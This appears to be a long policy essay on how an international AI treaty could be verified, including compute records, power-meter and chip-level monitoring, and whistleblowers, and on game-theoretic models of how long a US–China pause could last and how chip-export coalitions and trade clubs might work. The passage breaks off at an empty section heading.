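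Developers could keep a full record of their declared training runs, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose a few stretches at random, recompute them on a cluster that both countries trusted, and check whether the results matched the saved copies. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes linking every recorded update to the one before it, so that a developer can't replace part of the record later.

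Recomputing shows that the chips did the declared work, but not that they did nothing else. Inspectors would therefore compare the confirmed work with the total the chips could have done. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors confirm 90% of that, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained, which is too little for the secret run today but more than enough once the compute it needs falls tenfold. Declared totals are also imprecise, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that a developer honestly declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

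### Tests with power meters

Power use offers a separate check on these records. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their software could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways. The best version of the software caught at least 98% of these attempts, and the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

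Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that compares a chip's supply current with recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 monitored chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. They would also have to supervise the recording of permitted work closely, because a corrupted recording can stop the monitor from working without setting off an alarm. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, so the results may not carry over to frontier training.

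A meter for the whole building would be easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips switch together between calculating and exchanging results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It identified at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day.

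In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation. If the same held for the secret run, it would need between 5,600 and 10,600 H100s instead of 2,900. But nobody has yet tried the meter on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could be running at a given power reading, which would help inspectors check the totals that developers declare.

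### Devices on the cables and in the chips

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without letting inspectors read it. A device on the cables would turn the data into fingerprints, short codes that change if the data change, and send inspectors only those. The developer would keep the original data and, when challenged, submit them to a secure facility for checking. If a developer had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would reveal it 96% of the time, however many records there were.

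Each country could watch the device's output through simple optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design still has gaps, and they estimate that in the worst case someone could smuggle a large model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days.

Hardware could also enforce the rules. A small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it, could record or restrict what the chip does. Inspectors would then have less need to know where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of mechanisms built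 into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that full versions would come mainly with new chips, so many older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees.

### Watching for forbidden research

Nearly all these checks get harder as algorithms improve, so the draft treaty also restricts research. Aaron Scher, one of its drafters, has compiled 28 ways to support such restrictions. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that research can be very hard to detect. Developers appear to have worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. If the team tried to use monitored chips, inspectors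 could review its training code for methods that had not existed before the treaty.

People may be easier to monitor than experiments. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter, and many of them would probably obey a law banning the research. Others might report colleagues who didn't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty's offer of asylum to whistleblowers could also cover their families.

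If a secret project employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 87%. That falls to 18% if the project employs only 20 people, or if all 200 are so afraid of punishment that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it. Since possibly nobody will come forward, inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. Lie detector tests might help inspectors decide whom to question again, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable.

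A treaty could place resident auditors in known AI companies, just as the United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Staff with important skills might have to use monitored computers or work in secure rooms without personal devices. Several employees from different departments might also have to sign regular statements that the company was doing no forbidden research. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, but both countries would have to trust that system.

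Whistleblowers and interviews will become less useful as AI takes over research. A project run mostly by AI might have very few people who could report it, and copies of its models could run on unmonitored chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research bans too.

### What inspection gives away

The time estimates below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart, who made them before the recent tests with power meters.

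| Method | What it detects | What it exposes to the rival | Readiness | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registers and inspections** | Chips missing from declared sites | Where the chips are and how many there are | High | Under a year |
| **Satellite images** | Large hidden data centres | Only what is visible from above | High | Under a year |
| **Limits on connections** | Nothing directly, but they block large runs across pods | The layout of the data centre | High | Under a year |
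| **Recomputing samples** | False claims about declared work | Code, data and models, if the trusted cluster leaks | Medium | 1–5 years |
| **Power meters** | Undeclared training on monitored chips | When and how hard the chips work, and possibly more | Tested on one chip and in simulations | Under 2 years |
| **Traffic fingerprints** | Undeclared data leaving the site | The amount and timing of traffic | Design only | No estimate |
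| **Secure processors** | Forbidden work on any chip that has one | Little, unless the device has a flaw | Medium to low | 2–5 years |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Secret projects with human staff | Whatever those people know | High | Under a year |
| **Auditors and code review** | Forbidden research at known companies | Research plans and code | High for auditors, lower for automated review | No estimate |

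Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the security risk of being monitored is the main obstacle to arms control. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should be able to agree on smaller arsenals that leave both better off. To trust such an agreement, each must see enough of the other's forces to notice cheating, but what it sees may also show it how to win a war. If catching cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides can't reach an agreement that both want.

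For example, the United States might insist on inspecting 60 Chinese data centres, while China could safely open only 40 because the other 20 also contained military computers. No number of inspections would satisfy both, unless China moved its military computers elsewhere or a better method gave the United States the same confidence from inspecting 40 sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres and military installations apart for this reason. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors use different methods at different sites, depending on each site's sensitivity.

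Even a list of sites can be dangerous. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a talk by Vaynman, notes that monitoring can reveal military targets. With AI, inspectors might also carry home code or a copy of a model, which a rival could use at once. Power meters can leak information too. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that researchers have used similar physical signals to reconstruct models and even users' text. But their own detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so a slower meter that reveals less might be good enough.

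Many of the designs are meant to show inspectors whether a state is keeping to the limits without revealing the underlying information. A trusted cluster could recompute part of a training run and report only whether it matched the record. Until such a cluster exists, inspectors could live at the data centre, with only limited contact with their own government.

Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States station inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they used an X-ray machine to confirm that the factory was making only a permitted type of missile. Inspectors carried out about 850 on-site inspections under the treaty in all, according to *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2024). Checking the use of AI chips is harder because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, whereas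 a forbidden missile is forbidden wherever it is and whatever its owner does with it.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) thinks that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties has been. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. They could start with an incomplete system and close the gaps once they had the political will.

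*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If three layers each miss 30% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 2.7%. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have improved and tested them. If the 2,900 chips are in an undeclared building, there will be no sensors or monitored cables there. The United States would then have to rely mostly on its spies and on people inside the project willing to talk.

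## How long a two-country pause could last

Finding a secret project helps a country only if it still has time to respond to the breakout. This response window limits how long the United States and China could safely pause together. The AI Futures Project described such a pause in detail in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. That November, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how long one might last.

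### A pause from 2035 to 2040

The AI Futures Project calls its recommended course Plan A and stresses that it is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and most other countries join them by 2030. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the stages:

| Period | What developers do |
|---|---|
| **2029** | Use existing models but stop developing new ones |
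| **2030–35** | Raise capabilities in steps, up to the level of top human experts |
| **2035–39** | Stay at that level while researchers learn to train honest AI and check that it is safe |
| **From 2040** | Move on to superintelligence, provided the safety work has succeeded |

Under the inspection terms in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to all. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the chips its rival had added since signing, for example through built-in kill switches. Without this step, both would restart with a huge stock of chips and could reach superintelligence very quickly.

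Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Their analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years at roughly 48%, or about 28% over a five-year pause if the risk were the same every year. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Semafor's *View* similarly compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. These objections are good reasons to doubt that governments would sign, but a signed agreement might still last.

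### Starting at home

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that the United States could begin alone and bring in China later. They offered four options, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, for instance because they must use all their compute to serve customers.
2. **Compute minimums.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish that research.
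3. **A lag.** Companies may use AI in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it, perhaps at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

Lifland and colleagues like the risk ceiling best, because it slows companies only when slowing down makes them safer. But the ceiling needs competent assessors, and companies would press them for low risk estimates. Another of Gan's papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), adds that a government can guarantee both a ceiling and a final date only if it knows how productive safety research will be at worst. Plan A puts safety ahead of its 2040 date, so the pause might have to last longer than five years.

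A rule for all companies could slow development a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the "takeoff period" between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. If only one company followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly, and much of the benefit would be lost.

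These figures leave out foreign competitors. The 69-month pace leaves only 0.06% of compute for improving capabilities, and Gan calculates that a foreign follower six months behind would overtake after about 14 months. *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that pacing at home can gain at most about a year unless China also slows down. *America First* questions whether the United States needs China's cooperation at all, since the argument for needing it assumes that China would otherwise overtake.

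### Why a halted leader has about a year

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The difference comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower through publication, copying and theft. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

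Suppose the leader has been advancing one step a month and then stops. The follower is six steps behind and has kept pace by gaining 0.8 steps a month from the leader's ideas and 0.2 from its own research.

| Months since the leader stopped | Steps behind | Monthly gain from the leader's ideas | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
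| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At its original speed the follower would have needed six months, but it needs 12 because it gradually runs out of ideas to borrow. The general formula is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. In the example, *δ* is 0.133 and *u* is 4, which gives 12.1 months.

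Gan's full model also lets the follower's own research speed up as compute grows and AI improves. In this model, a follower six months behind catches up in 12 months if diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. This doesn't confirm the 12-month figure, because Gan took it from Lifland and colleagues and used it to calculate the diffusion rate. If Chinese companies depend less on American ideas, they would catch up sooner.

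The leader can gain time by guarding its ideas better. In the model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds only 1.3 months.

### When restraint at home backfires

Gan also estimates the worldwide chance of catastrophe if the leader slows down while the follower races. The estimate depends on whether the danger ends once the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because that country's AI can protect everyone, or whether each country's project remains dangerous until it is complete.

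| What the leader does | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends when both have finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Races** | 80% | 99% |
| **Pauses for 12 months and does safety research** | 29% | 94% |
| **Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety** | 41% | 86% |
| **Uses only older models for AI research** | 87% | 97% |
| **Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling** | 97% | 99% |

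If the follower is ignored, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. But in the middle column, both policies make the world less safe than a race would. They slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which has less safety knowledge and no limits of its own, time to catch up.

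This result challenges Lifland and colleagues, who want most of the delay to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Their advice makes sense if the follower slows down too. They would also relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas the leader in Gan's model sticks to its policy.

In the right-hand column, the ceiling leaves the risk unchanged and the lag lowers it slightly. The claim that domestic restraint raises global risk therefore holds only if the first country's success ends the danger for everyone. If it doesn't, the larger problem with one-sided restraint is that it leaves most of the danger in place.

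To stay ahead permanently, the leader must also keep improving its capabilities, which Gan estimates would take at least 0.86% of its compute. The 12-month pause avoids this requirement only because the pause ends just as the follower catches up, leaving no time to react to surprises.

### What each country would pay for monitoring

A joint pause can last longer because neither country falls behind while both keep to it. If the first arrival ends the danger, Gan's model puts the chance of catastrophe at 27% after a joint pause of 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. If it doesn't, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%, so the countries would still need safety rules after the restart.

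Either country might cheat, however. Gan uses the same payoffs for both:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **You advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these figures, Gan values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

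Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the rival has a response window of *w* months. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for that long is e^(−*mw*). A country that discovers cheating in time will restart its own programme, since racing pays 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A cheat thus gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it doesn't. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

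2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while cooperation raises it by 1.5 compared with a race. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

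With a 12-month window, 0.0319 findings a month are enough to deter cheating, even though inspectors would discover only 32% of breakouts in time. This is because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. But few governments would feel safe if an attempted breakout had a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring cost less than a third as much.

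### Why the window shrinks

Neither country's AI improves during a pause, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A country that cheats after a year therefore starts from the same capability it had on the first day, but its research is twice as fast as it would have been then.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
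|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, effective monitoring would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it could get by racing, so both would refuse to pay for it. The gap between their AI would still be the same as when the pause began, so the visible gap is a poor guide to how much time remains.

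A treaty would also need detection deadlines that get shorter as the pause goes on. If a breakout began in month 12 and inspectors discovered it ten months later, they would have met a one-year standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
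| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | They never start |
| **Both do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12.4 |
| **Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive** | They never start |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for as long as the model applies. Gan's pause is scheduled to end after 36 months, so a breakout that starts after month 31.8 would not succeed before then.

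Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of a 36-month joint pause by about a third. The payoff from cooperation would rise from 2.5 to 2.6, so both countries would pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat. A window of 5.44 months would then be enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also by Gan, explains that such work is valuable early on because what researchers learn makes every later stage of development safer.

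### Rivals that are more alike

If the two countries have equally capable AI, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress at the original speed, and until month 22.8 if it takes the whole 18-month takeoff period.

A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would buy that much at the original price. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

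The main example may overstate the gap between the United States and China. Its follower does as much of its own research as a country with about one-sixtieth (1.7%) of the leader's compute, while 80,000 Hours estimates that China has about one-sixteenth of American compute. If both countries used the same share of their compute for research, Chinese research would run at about a quarter of American speed. In the closest case Gan calculates, cooperation ends in month 8.

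Plan A would deliberately make the countries more alike by publishing research and letting companies around the world catch up. Gan's paper on racing companies partly supports this, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Between countries, however, openness also removes the gap that would delay a country that cheated.

### Which results hold up

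The figure of 18.9 months depends on payoffs that Gan chose to illustrate the argument. No evidence shows how much a government values control over AI compared with survival. The result also changes when Gan uses the risks from the takeoff model. In that model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so restarting after a breakout would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting would be worth at least 0. The threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

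After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that each country can credibly threaten to restart development if the other cheats. This makes cooperation possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% risk, the countries gain so little by cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Such an agreement therefore works only if the danger is large enough to justify the cost, but small enough that each country would still restart if the other cheated.

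Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false alarm might restart the race, and a government might doubt a true report or hide how it learned of a violation. Gan accounts for the resources that monitoring requires, but not for the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

The main example fixes the leader's response window (the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats) at 12 months, but the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader could gain a decisive lead with 12 months of full-speed progress, its window would shrink faster than the follower's, and cooperation would end in month 12.4. If it had to complete the takeoff period before gaining that lead, cooperation would still end in month 18.9.

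Overtaking the leader may not be decisive. Suppose the follower breaks out of the pause on the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower passes the leader's old level, but the leader restarts with far more research capacity and still completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or blackmail the leader.

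Even with perfect inspectors, both countries might still race. In this example, they pay for 0.05 findings a month at the start of the pause, which is more than deterrence requires. Excluding the cost of monitoring, a country that expects its rival to comply gets 2.5 by complying and 2.2 by cheating. If it expects its rival to cheat, it gets 0.8 by complying and 1.0 by cheating. Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to comply.

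The most robust result is that the window shrinks as compute grows, which happens in every version of the model that has a window. Doubling the length of the takeoff period moves the final date only from 18.9 to 19.1 months. A treaty could stop the window from shrinking by freezing the number of chips. The council in MIRI's draft could do this by limiting production. Plan A allows production to grow fourfold each year, and at that rate the number of chips would eventually double about every six months, as Gan assumes.

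By Gan's formula for equal rivals, a country that had paused for four years could then do in under two months what would have taken 18 months at the start. Plan A would address this by letting the other country destroy the new chips. Gan's game doesn't test this, because players can stop or punish cheating only by racing.

The formula also assumes that the cheating country can use all its research chips in secret. If it could hide only 1% of them from inspectors, the same work would take about 13 months, and the five-year pause would end before the work was finished.

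## A coalition of allies that relies on chips and market access

Under a rival plan to a joint pause, the United States and its allies would protect their lead in AI together, agree on safety rules among themselves and bargain with China from a position of strength. This plan could begin without China's consent, which a joint pause needs from the first day.

### From the entente to Chips for Peace

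In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei called this an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries accepted the offer, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance democracies had when the Soviet Union fell.

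That outline had no common safety rules. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, had put them at the centre of a similar plan three months earlier. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier models that could endanger global security, and leave other models to national law.
- They would share the benefits of AI, for example through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
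- They would keep chips, large-scale cloud computing and dangerous models from countries that refused to join.

Shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. An international organisation would set the standards and check compliance, but each country would write the rules into its own law. A country that broke them could lose its membership and its supply of chips. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips and models as its share of the benefits, then leave and keep them. Giving members remote access to a data centre in another member country instead would reduce that risk, because the supplier could cut off the access.

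In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei added safety rules to his plan. He wanted laws similar to those for aircraft that would require independent tests of every large model and let the government block dangerous ones. The coalition would coordinate these laws, share chips and defend its members against hostile AI. Democracies would found it, and other countries could join later if they met its standards. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three months later, he called for slowing the frontier.

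### Withholding chips

O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML could supply. A coalition could use this position in five steps:

1. Members refuse to sell advanced AI chips to an outsider.
2. They also refuse to sell the equipment it would need to make such chips itself.
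3. They look for chips that reach it through smugglers or through data centres in other countries.
4. The outsider runs fewer experiments and trains fewer large models, so its developers fall further behind.
5. Members use their longer lead to develop AI more carefully, or offer chips in return for safety rules.

The United States began the first two steps in October 2022, when it tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It later extended the controls to countries from which chips might reach China (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration published a global rule. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes would have received no chips, and most other countries would have faced intermediate restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule that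 May, days before it was due to take effect.

Chinese companies can still buy some American chips legally. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 calculates about as fast as the older H100.

Companies can also rent chips abroad, although the export licences that the United States introduced in November 2026 were partly meant to limit this. Smugglers supply an unknown number more. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to PBS News. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had already called for stronger enforcement.

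China also gets AI chips from its own manufacturers. Huawei and other companies design them, but their factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so the equipment controls matter even when Washington permits some chip sales.

### How much the controls have slowed China

Amodei calls the controls "a major contributor" to the American lead. His company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from tighter controls, but the claim is plausible. Chinese companies would presumably have bought more chips if they could have, although American companies might have outspent them anyway.

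The controls' effect on Chinese AI models is harder to see, partly because Chinese developers also learn from American ideas. In Gan's model, slower growth in a follower's research capacity delayed its catch-up by little more than a month. Nobody has measured how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls.

More efficient algorithms also weaken the controls over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. China, with about one-sixteenth of the American compute, could then match today's best model in about two and a half years, if it devoted the same share of its chips to training. At a factor of 60 each year, the fastest estimate that Barnett cites, this would take about eight months.

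The Americans would have advanced further by then, so controls may preserve a lead, but they can't keep a particular dangerous ability from a rival for long. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the controls "structurally transient" for this reason, and point out that anyone can already download models capable of serious harm.

### Certifying countries

A coalition could rely on its customers as well as its chips. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work as follows:

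1. Members agree on minimum standards. They might, for example, require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country writes the standards into law, and its own regulator supervises its companies. A small country can ask the organisation to monitor them instead.
3. The organisation checks the country's laws and enforcement, then decides whether to certify it.
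4. Members ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips to those countries.
5. A country that doesn't enforce these bans loses its own certificate.

The import ban could reach far beyond software. For instance, it might cover a medicine designed with AI from an uncertified country.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each country usually wants others to bear the cost of punishing an offender. Here, a country that doesn't join in the punishment loses its own access to the market. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a country with an important market left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

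National regulators would handle most company secrets, so members would expose less to their rivals than under a treaty with foreign inspectors in every data centre. However, the plan leaves out military and intelligence AI, so a certified country could enforce every civilian rule while its army secretly tried to build a superintelligence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that many existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, also exempt defence.

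The same study found evaluation bodies in 11 jurisdictions, but only the EU's could act on its own findings. Most members would therefore need stronger regulators before they could earn a certificate. Governments have built comparable systems in other fields. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

Catalini and colleagues give an economic reason for such a scheme. AI agents can do more and more work cheaply, but people still need time to check it. A company gains by skipping the checks if others bear much of the resulting harm, and countries face the same temptation when they compete. They therefore propose an "economic entente" of democracies that would block AI services that lack proof of safety. Since these countries include the world's largest markets, companies would have to prove their services safe in order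 to make money.

Companies would supply part of the proof through cryptographic receipts, which are tamper-evident records of which model did a task and what it did. A receipt can confirm that a company used an approved model, but not that the evaluators were right to approve it. Border checks would also miss a model that someone downloads and runs at home.

### What a small tariff can do

The penalty for staying out can be milder than a complete ban. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) studies a club whose members charge at least a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. In one example, the minimum price is $25 a tonne, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The table gives the US gains and losses in billions of dollars a year.

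| | Joins, no tariff | Stays out, no tariff | Joins, 4% tariff | Stays out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cutting emissions** | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| **Less climate damage** | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Trade** | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total** | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining the club, because it would enjoy most of the climate benefit anyway, but with the tariff it would gain $44.1 billion. Much of this gain comes from tariffs on countries outside the club, so it shrinks as the club grows, and nobody would pay the tariff if every country joined. But the larger the club becomes, the more a country would lose by leaving.

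Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 regions. None joined without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. But at $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region. With medium tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50, because so many regions preferred to stay outside and pay the tariff.

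A club with stricter requirements can therefore achieve less than one with looser requirements. Requiring AI testing and incident reports might resemble the $25 target, but giving up superintelligence would probably be a far greater sacrifice for a country than meeting even the $100 target.

### When the prize is power

Suppose a country would lose $100 billion a year by staying outside an AI club, but believes that racing gives it a 10% chance of a strategic advantage worth $5 trillion. That chance has an expected value of $500 billion, so the penalty would have to last more than five years to outweigh it. If the country expects the race to end in two years, it expects to lose only $200 billion and stays outside.

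A government might also refuse to trade its security for economic benefits. One that believed Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen would be unlikely to accept being three years behind in return for lower tariffs. It could also retaliate against the penalty, which Nordhaus assumes outsiders don't do. China answered American trade measures in 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which many industries need.

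A country that already doubts that the winner could control a superintelligence sees much less value in winning, so a moderate trade penalty, such as reduced market access, may still be enough to deter it from racing.

### Shutting China out

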